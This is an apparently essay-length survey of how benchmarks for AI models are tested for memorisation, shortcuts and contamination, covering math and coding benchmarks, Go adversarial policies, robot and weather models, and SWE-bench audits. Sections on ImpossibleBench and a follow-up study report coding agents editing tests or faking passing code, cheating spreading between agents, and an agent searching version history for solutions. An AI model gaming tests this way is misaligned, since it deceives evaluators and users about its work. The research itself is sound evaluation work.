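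On another dataset, a model had to say whether a sentence was true of two photographs. An edit might change "dogs" to "cats" in a sentence about two dogs facing each other. The model's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original items to 61.1% on the edited ones, and it got every version of an item right only 30.1% of the time. This inconsistency would have been hard to predict from its accuracy on the original items alone.

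Contrast sets test for shortcuts, but when language models began to train on much of the internet, researchers became more worried that models might have memorized test problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, instead of altering the old ones, and called the set GSM1k. They matched the new problems to the old ones by human solve rate, number of steps and size of answer.

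Some families of smaller models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models of the time barely dropped. (An early version of the paper reported a maximum drop of 13 points.) Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization was partly responsible. The correlation was only moderate, though, and the two sets of problems were matched by hand, so they may differ slightly in difficulty.

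*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) automated the alterations. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, and a program filled each one with 50 combinations of names and numbers. Most models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. The researchers took this as evidence that the models matched patterns from training instead of reasoning.

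In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that ordinary sampling noise would produce much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance on each of 100 independent problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, so scores of 76% on one set and 84% on another are unsurprising. They also noted that the variants often used larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both, so the best models showed hardly any drop to explain.

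A separate part of *GSM-Symbolic* is harder to dismiss. The researchers added remarks that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, lost about 17 points on problems like this. A pupil who has learned that schoolbook problems never contain useless facts might make the same mistake, but the right answer is not in doubt, because the smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

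Recent models rarely fail on items this simple, so researchers now have to look for inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in families of four related questions. One task is to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they got all four attempts that make up a family's score right in 85.8% of cases.

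Much of that gap comes from requiring four correct answers. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts gets all four right about 89% of the time. The 85.8% still matters to someone who needs four correct answers in a row, but it doesn't show that changing the question made the models fail. Kelly and colleagues also chose their seed questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the scores don't describe easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

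### MaxxBench

Coding agents can gain more from memorizing solutions, because a whole solution can run to hundreds of lines. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to a public project, so the solution, its tests and the discussion about it are all online. Datacurve tried to avoid this with DeepSWE by commissioning new tasks, often from the projects' maintainers.

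Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, reports in the talk *DeepSWE* that the tasks' instructions average 2,158 characters and their reference solutions 668 lines, and that an agent's solution changes seven files on average. If a task asks for a function that can call both ordinary and asynchronous code (code that finishes later, while the program continues), the tests check both, but they don't require a solution to use the author's names for internal helper functions.

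Datacurve also tried to stop agents from looking up solutions during the test. In the runs that its team examined, including runs on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a solution from a project's version history 25% of the time. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE therefore deletes all history after the starting point, and according to Epoch AI, agents work without internet access. Later models may still be trained on the tasks, because Datacurve has published them with the reference solutions.

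MaxxBench tests for that familiarity by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced it in October 2026 and reported that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models, running both through the same software.

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
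| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

They ran each original task four times and each altered task twice. If all these attempts were independent, the standard errors of the drops would be about 4.3 and 4.0 points, and noise would be a poor explanation for the drops. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In a pessimistic case, where a model always or never solves a given version of a task and its results on the two versions are independent, the standard errors rise to 6.9 and 6.3 points, and DeepSeek's drop is slightly less than two standard errors. The true standard errors are probably between these values, so the drops are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain by several points.

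Difficulty is a more serious rival explanation. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same maintenance task with the same tests, once starting from code the project's developers had written and once from code the agent itself had left after earlier tasks. Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code.

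Nobody had altered those tasks to stop agents from relying on memory. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed at least one earlier test, so the agents were often building on broken code. MaxxBench's changes are deliberate and come with working reference solutions, so readers cannot simply subtract 5.6 points from its drops. The comparison does show that different starting code can by itself lower an agent's score by several points.

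Changing a task's requirements raises a similar problem. If the altered task requires lowercase filenames, an agent that uses capitals may be reproducing a remembered solution or may have overlooked a small instruction. Shi reports that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in roughly two thirds of the runs that Datacurve examined, so such omissions are common. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by adding equally small requirements to tasks that no model has seen.

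Kimi-K3.1-Pro's outputs have included hidden grading rules from a different benchmark, which is some independent reason to suspect that it memorized the original tasks. But its score fell only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek's, a difference well within the noise. The most useful comparison would be with an agent that scored about as well on the original tasks and kept its score on the altered ones. That result would show that the altered tasks are not much harder, and would make memorization or overly narrow training a much more likely explanation for Kimi's drop. Because the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, memorization and greater difficulty both remain plausible, and I would not estimate how much each contributed.

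### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

Testers can also search for failures without changing an existing item. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a free Go program that plays better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead.

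Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. When the new program looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could learn from weaknesses that an ordinary opponent would miss. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

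One of the resulting strategies got KataGo to pass before it had captured some hopeless enemy stones. Human players would have agreed to remove these stones, but KataGo lost under the rules that computers use for scoring. Go players objected that losing on this technicality was hardly a defeat, much as one might object to an ambiguous change in a test item.

Another strategy wins under any rules. The attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

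Amateurs can beat the attacker, so it does not win simply by being a better Go player. Its strategy is also simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help. Years of games against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the third, they used a different type of network, a vision transformer. The defences helped against earlier attackers, but newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

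Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, which suggests that the defended programs had learned to handle particular ring positions but not a general rule for when a ring is safe. A defence may therefore survive every known attack only because nobody has trained a new attacker against it.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Testers searching for failures need a way to recognise them. In Go they can use the rules of the game, and in the sciences they can sometimes use physical laws. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, folds up together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that attaches to it. Drug designers want to know where the ligand will attach. For a familiar protein, a program can predict this correctly either from the forces between atoms or by reproducing the positions of similar ligands in its training data.

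Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-Folding Learn the Physics of Protein-Ligand Interactions*. They took the enzyme CDK2, which binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and changed the amino acids that touch the ATP. In one version they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill much of the pocket where ATP binds.

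The four programs tested were AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With the glycine version, they still placed the ATP in its old position. With the phenylalanine version, their predictions were still strongly biased towards the original site, and some contained physically impossible overlaps between atoms.

The overlapping atoms are the clearest failures, since no experiment is needed to show that they are wrong. The glycine result is more open to dispute. The researchers inferred from physics that the ATP should no longer bind there, but they did not make the altered protein and test it, and unchanged parts of the chain could still attract the ATP. The programs also have to output a position for every molecule, so one that correctly treated the binding as very weak could indicate this only through a low confidence score.

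Even so, such large changes ought to have moved the predictions more than they did. The practical worry is milder changes, such as a mutation in the binding site of a virus or tumour that stops a drug from working. A program that mostly reproduces a memorised position could miss the effect of such a mutation. The test is a good reason to check for this error, but it provides little evidence of how often the error occurs with the one or two mutations that designers commonly study.

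### Weather models that never saw a strong hurricane

Another way to keep a model from relying on memorized cases is to leave the test unchanged and remove cases from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They use "gray swan" to mean a storm that is physically possible but stronger than any in the historical record. Nobody can test a model on a storm that hasn't happened, so they left recorded strong storms out of the training data to make them unfamiliar to the model.

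Researchers trained versions of FourCastNet, a weather model that learns from decades of reconstructed past weather. They trained one version on all the data. For another, they removed all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, then tested it on Category 5 storms. It predicted that a storm was coming but would reach only about Category 2. In use, this kind of error could be disastrous, because people would prepare for a much weaker storm.

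Both versions of the model were tested on the same storms, so the fully trained version's better forecasts can't be explained by Category 5 storms being harder to forecast. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast them there, apparently using what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This suggests the model could generalize across regions, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

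Unlike the Go attacks, which exposed a failure in a model that people use, this experiment tested a training method, and only on one model design. The training data for forecasters' models includes Category 5 storms. Other designs, or models with physical equations built in, might extrapolate better. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a learned model's forecast of a record-breaking storm, even if the model has excellent average scores, until someone has run the same test on it.

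### Robots that fit their benchmark

Testers have unusual control over robot benchmarks because most run in simulation, where a tester can move any object. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five of these benchmarks. The most popular was LIBERO, in which a simulated robot follows written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it.

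The researchers first tested whether a model could score well without the abilities that the benchmarks are supposed to measure. They built a small model, with about 90 million weights, that could not read. Because each benchmark uses a fixed list of instructions, the model could look up an entry for each task instead. The table compares its scores with the best published results from other models trained by imitation. In CALVIN, a model attempts five tasks in a row, and its score is the average number it completes.

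| Benchmark | Small model | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Object tasks | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unfamiliar table scene | 3.24 of 5 | 4.78 of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The small model's scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best of several saved versions on each set of tasks. Even so, a model that can't read should not score near the top on a test of following instructions. Jiang and colleagues add that other high-scoring models may still be capable, but a high LIBERO score doesn't show that they are.

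In CALVIN's training data, the blocks on the table start in many different positions, but the official test always puts them in the same ones. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the average number of tasks completed by X-VLA, one of the stronger models they tested, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Two older models, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer tasks on average.

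Earlier projects had changed LIBERO's scenes and instructions and also found large drops, but they used conditions that the models had never trained on. Those drops could mean only that the models generalise poorly to new conditions. A drop within the training range is stronger evidence that developers had tuned their models to the official test. Some block positions may still be harder to reach than others, so difficulty could account for part of the drop.

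In a control experiment, the researchers kept CALVIN's fixed block positions but drew new sequences of tasks, and scores moved by at most 0.11. On LIBERO, new starting states from the official generator changed success rates by less than a percentage point over 10,000 runs per model. The models had therefore adapted to the narrow conditions from which the official cases came rather than memorised particular cases, and a fresh test set made in the same way would not have revealed this.

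Weaker and stronger models failed on different changes to SimplerEnv's block-stacking task. When the researchers asked for the yellow block on the green one instead of the green on the yellow, the weaker models' performance fell most. The stronger models handled this change, but their performance fell sharply when the target block stood on another block instead of on the table. The benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, and the failures are consistent with a model that treats every block as if it were on the table.

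SimplerEnv also puts no limit on where training data comes from. X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 96 official trials after broad training on real and simulated robots. The researchers also trained a separate tiny model for each task on 120 demonstrations, recorded in simulation under conditions very close to the test, and together these models succeeded in 91 of 96. A high score on SimplerEnv may therefore reflect either broad ability or training data that closely matches the test.

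Papers on these benchmarks usually report only average scores, which often aren't enough to tell whether a difference is real or noise, as in the 14-point example. Jiang and colleagues worked out which claimed improvements would be statistically significant whatever the individual trial results were. Only 19.8% of claims to beat the previous best on LIBERO met this standard, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Significance is easier to prove on RoboTwin 2.0 because it has fewer published results, and so larger gaps between scores. Many of the improvements that fell short may be real, but the papers didn't include enough data to show it.

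### From a failure to a failure rate

All these tests can prove that a failure exists, but the failure rates they report depend on how the testers chose the inputs. Suppose that three testers of the multiplier always use 3 as the second factor and choose the first factor differently:

- With random numbers, the model fails on one in 131,072, or 0.0008%.
- With the 20 powers of ten that fit into 64 bits, it fails on the last three, or 15%.
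- With the 64 powers of two, it fails on 47, or 73%.

To get the failure rate in use, someone would have to sort the inputs into kinds, find the error rate eₖ for each kind k, and weight it by the share wₖ of real inputs that are of that kind:

rate in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ.

An adversarial test can give a good estimate of one eₖ, but it usually gives no information about wₖ. Wang and colleagues measured how often KataGo loses to an opponent that builds rings, but not how many opponents do so. Before they published, probably almost none did. Afterwards anyone could learn the strategy, so KataGo's failure rate in use could rise without any change to the model.

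The weights in the formula can also differ between users of the same model. CALVIN's official test puts all the weight on one arrangement of blocks, and the altered test spreads it over the whole training range. A household robot would encounter a different mixture, and the only direct way to learn that mixture is to sample from actual use.

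## Experiments on models that aim at the score

The drops on MaxxBench have at least two possible explanations because outsiders don't know what the models trained on. Researchers who train the models themselves can avoid this problem by adding a known amount of practice, or a known number of leaked test items, and measuring how much the score rises.

### Giving every model the same practice

In 2023 and 2024, newer language models seemed to get more out of the same amount of computation than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this lead with 56 models, which had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They tested them on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models trained with more computation score higher, so the researchers fitted a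 formula that allows for it:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

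The researchers suspected that developers were training models for the tests. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention putting question-and-answer material into the training data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. Most of the data was secret, so nobody could undo this in the newer models. The researchers instead gave every model more training of this kind. Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retaking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retaking GSM8K.

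The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, so the newer models' lead disappeared. On both tests the remaining difference was about half a point and not statistically significant, and on MMLU it slightly favoured the older models.

To check that practice could produce such a lead, the researchers used only older models and trained copies of them for one pass through the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When the researchers trained both the originals and the copies further on the practice material, the difference fell to 0.6 points on both tests.

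The half-point difference on GSM8K is imprecise. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the remaining difference a standard error of 3.2 points, so the newer models could still have a real lead of several points. The comparison also holds training computation fixed, so it leaves out reductions in the computation needed to run a model. The newer Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but needs far more to run.

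### When practice is real learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of practice as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. A model that has practised mathematics problems may likewise have become better at mathematics. If 600,000 problems taught the older models something real, the fact that they caught up shows that the newer models' skill can come from fairly little practice, but not that the skill was fake.

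One way to find out is to change the format of the questions but keep the knowledge they require. MMLU normally lists four lettered answers and asks the model to pick one. In a cloze version, the model never sees the list. Researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. Newer models led older ones by about 7 points with lettered answers, but the difference on the cloze version was less than 1 point and not statistically significant, which means the newer models had mostly become better at lettered questions without knowing much more.

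The reverse happened on HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Newer models had no significant lead on either in their usual cloze format, but listing the answers with letters gave them leads of 11 and 12 points. Memorised test items are unlikely to explain these leads, since the questions were the same in both formats.

Suppose the developer of the invented multiplier trains it on the 47 powers of two that it gets wrong as a first factor, until it gets them all right. If it has learned how to multiply round binary numbers, it should also be right when the first factor is 393,216, which is three times 131,072 and was not in the practice set. If it still fails there, the developer has improved little beyond the score on powers of two.

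Skill is harder to separate from familiarity in mathematics, where the practice material itself may teach new methods. Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the same small model's accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of its 1,000 practice examples.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question by trial and error. It then attempts the benchmark's other questions repeatedly, without seeing the answers, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. This can make the model more consistent and accustom it to the format, but it provides no worked solutions from outside. Because training on the test questions could be seen as contamination, the researchers trained the model on half of them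 and tested it on the other half, and the scores were almost the same.

Several research groups adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, and their versions' reported scores averaged 27 points above the original's. After all the models went through Wang and Heckel's procedure, most of this lead disappeared, and the original beat some of the adapted versions. But a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead. This is good evidence of real learning, because the other models had the same chance to adapt to the test.

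The most useful measurement is how far one model still leads another after both have had equal practice and the test format has changed. Equal practice alone can hide real learning if the practice material teaches the same skill.

### Planting test items in the training data

Contamination is easier to study in a controlled way, because researchers can count the leaked items. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and divided them into groups. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others at random places, between 4 and 144 times each. They also removed near-duplicates, since many benchmarks contain questions that give away the answers to others. The groups were otherwise alike, so differences in accuracy between them measure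 the effect of contamination.

| Model size | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million weights | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion weights | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Even a small leak can therefore raise a model's score. For the middle model, the researchers estimate that one copy of 10,000 questions, about 0.003% of the training data, could add as much as 3 points.

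These models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, which was once the standard recommendation. Developers now usually train on much more, which reduces the effect of contamination. With 15 times the standard amount of text, the smallest model got no measurable benefit from 12 copies spread throughout its training. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early and then continued with five times the standard amount of clean text. Even 144 copies then gave no measurable advantage. Some of the advantage remained, however, when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

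The researchers also tested OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, starting from a partly trained version. Training it on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining normal training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the reason is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If γᵢ is the size of the training step i and λ is the strength of the decay, whatever the model learned at step s is multiplied by

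(1 − γₛ₊₁λ) · (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − γₜλ)

by step t. Once this product is close to zero, little of the original change to the weights is left. In the experiments, models forgot test items even faster than the formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a very large model, had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. This is little comfort if test items leak near the end of training, when the model sees little new text afterwards.

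It is less certain that models forget leaked items completely. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the advantage fades, but 144 copies still gave a statistically significant advantage after the same amount of further training. The smallest number of copies did too, but the numbers in between did not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly in difficulty, which could also explain some of the advantage from 144 copies.

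A vague memory of the right answer may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question, but MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, requires the model to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 344 million weights on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum.

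The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. In both cases accuracy fell to almost zero. Because the models' training data is known, this confirms that altered variants can expose memorisation. These models were too small to have much mathematical ability. The drop would probably be smaller for a large model, which could solve some of the altered problems by working them out.

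Random sampling also revealed the memorisation. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, but testers can turn this off. Compared with no randomness, an ordinary level reduced accuracy by a factor of about 2 for models trained on few or no copies of the test, and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. When a model is reproducing a long solution from memory, one unusual token can stop it from reproducing the rest.

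Schaeffer and colleagues also found a possible complication for the equal-practice method. When they trained the models further on MATH's separate practice problems, the correct test solutions became more likely for models that had seen few copies and less likely for those that had seen many, apparently because the new training overwrote what they had memorised. If the same happens in larger models, equal practice could remove some of the benefit of contamination along with differences in familiarity, so a lead that disappears after practice might have come from contamination or familiarity. Changing the format, as with MMLU, helps to tell the two apart.

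The most extreme experiment used larger models. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French language models, some of which the researchers deliberately trained on benchmark test sets in the last stage. Compared with similar models that had not seen the test sets, MMLU accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.9% with 8 billion weights and from 52.2% to 79.8% with 24 billion. Neither model came close to a perfect score, and the researchers think this is because the ordinary text in the training mix kept the models from memorising everything. When another language model graded stories by the 8-billion-weight version, scores for coherence, style and originality each dropped by about half a point on a five-point scale.

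Some scores also rose on tests that had not leaked. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy went from 39.4% to 56.3% when test data made up 16% of the final mix. Its accuracy hardly changed on the first round of Adversarial NLI. MMLU includes medical questions, so training on the leaked items may have helped with CareQA. A developer can't rule out contamination by showing that the model also improved on one clean benchmark.

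### Tests that no honest program can pass

Coding agents can also raise their scores by getting a program past the tests without doing what the task asks. On an ordinary benchmark, this can look like success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects it by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. If the task is to write a function that doubles a number, a changed test might require the function to return 5 when given 2. An agent that does what the task asks will fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

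The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software projects, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. They changed a single expected answer in one version and added a test that contradicted an existing one in the other. For the main results, they instructed agents to give the task description priority, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose expected answer had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a changed expected answer. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that passed the tests but didn't do what the task asked for.

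A language model wrote the changes, so some might not have made the task impossible. On SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any change that still let the original correct solution pass, or that let a task pass with no solution at all. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

Some of the passes may also have been in good faith, because an agent that sees an unexpected answer in a test may conclude that the user wanted that answer, as a programmer with a vague request might. This is much less plausible when two tests contradict each other, since no consistent reading of the task satisfies both. The 54% is therefore better evidence of a preference for passing than the 76%. A low rate can also be misleading, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest.

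The researchers identified some causes by changing one condition at a time. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The same change reduced the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 from more than 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, giving agents a way to hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

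An agent can often pass ordinary SWE-bench honestly, so it has less reason to cheat there, and these results don't imply that 54% of GPT-5's successes on it were fake. The experiments also don't show where the preference came from. Training that rewards passing tests is an obvious candidate, but Zhong and colleagues did not vary the training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's cheating rate also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The instructions always forbade cheating and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete as specified.

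When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed their teammates' code and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat shows agents a method that works and suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. About 96% copied a cheat marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. Permission therefore matters, but most agents seem to need only a working example. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

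A single sentence could also make agents cheat without any example. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 agents that had an empty team file and did not read that sentence, 4 cheated. This result matters for ordinary benchmarks because their instructions often describe the scoring.

Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so the effect had to come from the text in the agent's context.

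Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the label experiments because Vaid assigned only the planted cheater at random. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating must depend heavily on the task.

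The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one, while all the OpenAI models in the study cheated more after seeing one. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But the gap between 7% and 94% for the same weights is a good reason to test agents in teams if people will use them that way.

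## Audits of released models and public leaderboards

Outsiders who audit a released model can check the test that produced its score and study what the model writes, but they can't plant test items in its training data or train it further. OpenAI's checks on two popular coding benchmarks led it to withdraw its support for both within a year.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can change code to resolve a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects. The projects' programmers had already solved each problem, and their tests are used to grade the model's change. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and check that the new code hasn't broken anything else. The model doesn't see the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

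Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so other fixes that work can fail. In one task, users had complained that a program ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model had to make the program print a warning in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and rejected any task to which at least one of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks that August, and GPT-4o's best score on them was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from removing hard tasks. OpenAI warned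 at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required some detail of the original fix. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name crashed before the tests could start. The tests for another task covered three bugs, although its description mentioned only one.

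The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a model tended to fail. Faulty tasks are more common among those, just as wrong answer keys are more common in a filtered test. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, not far above the best model.

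Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. One of these tasks required a new parameter called edit_only, which the task didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that later versions of the software had a parameter of that name.

OpenAI looked for more evidence of contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given little more than a task's identification number, reproduced details of the task description and the code that fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model could reproduce. The examples are good evidence of contamination,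 but they don't show how much it raised any model's score.

The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire a benchmark whose leaked answers inflated its rivals' scores. But OpenAI's examples of the leak included its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests it described.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The same questioning procedure had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

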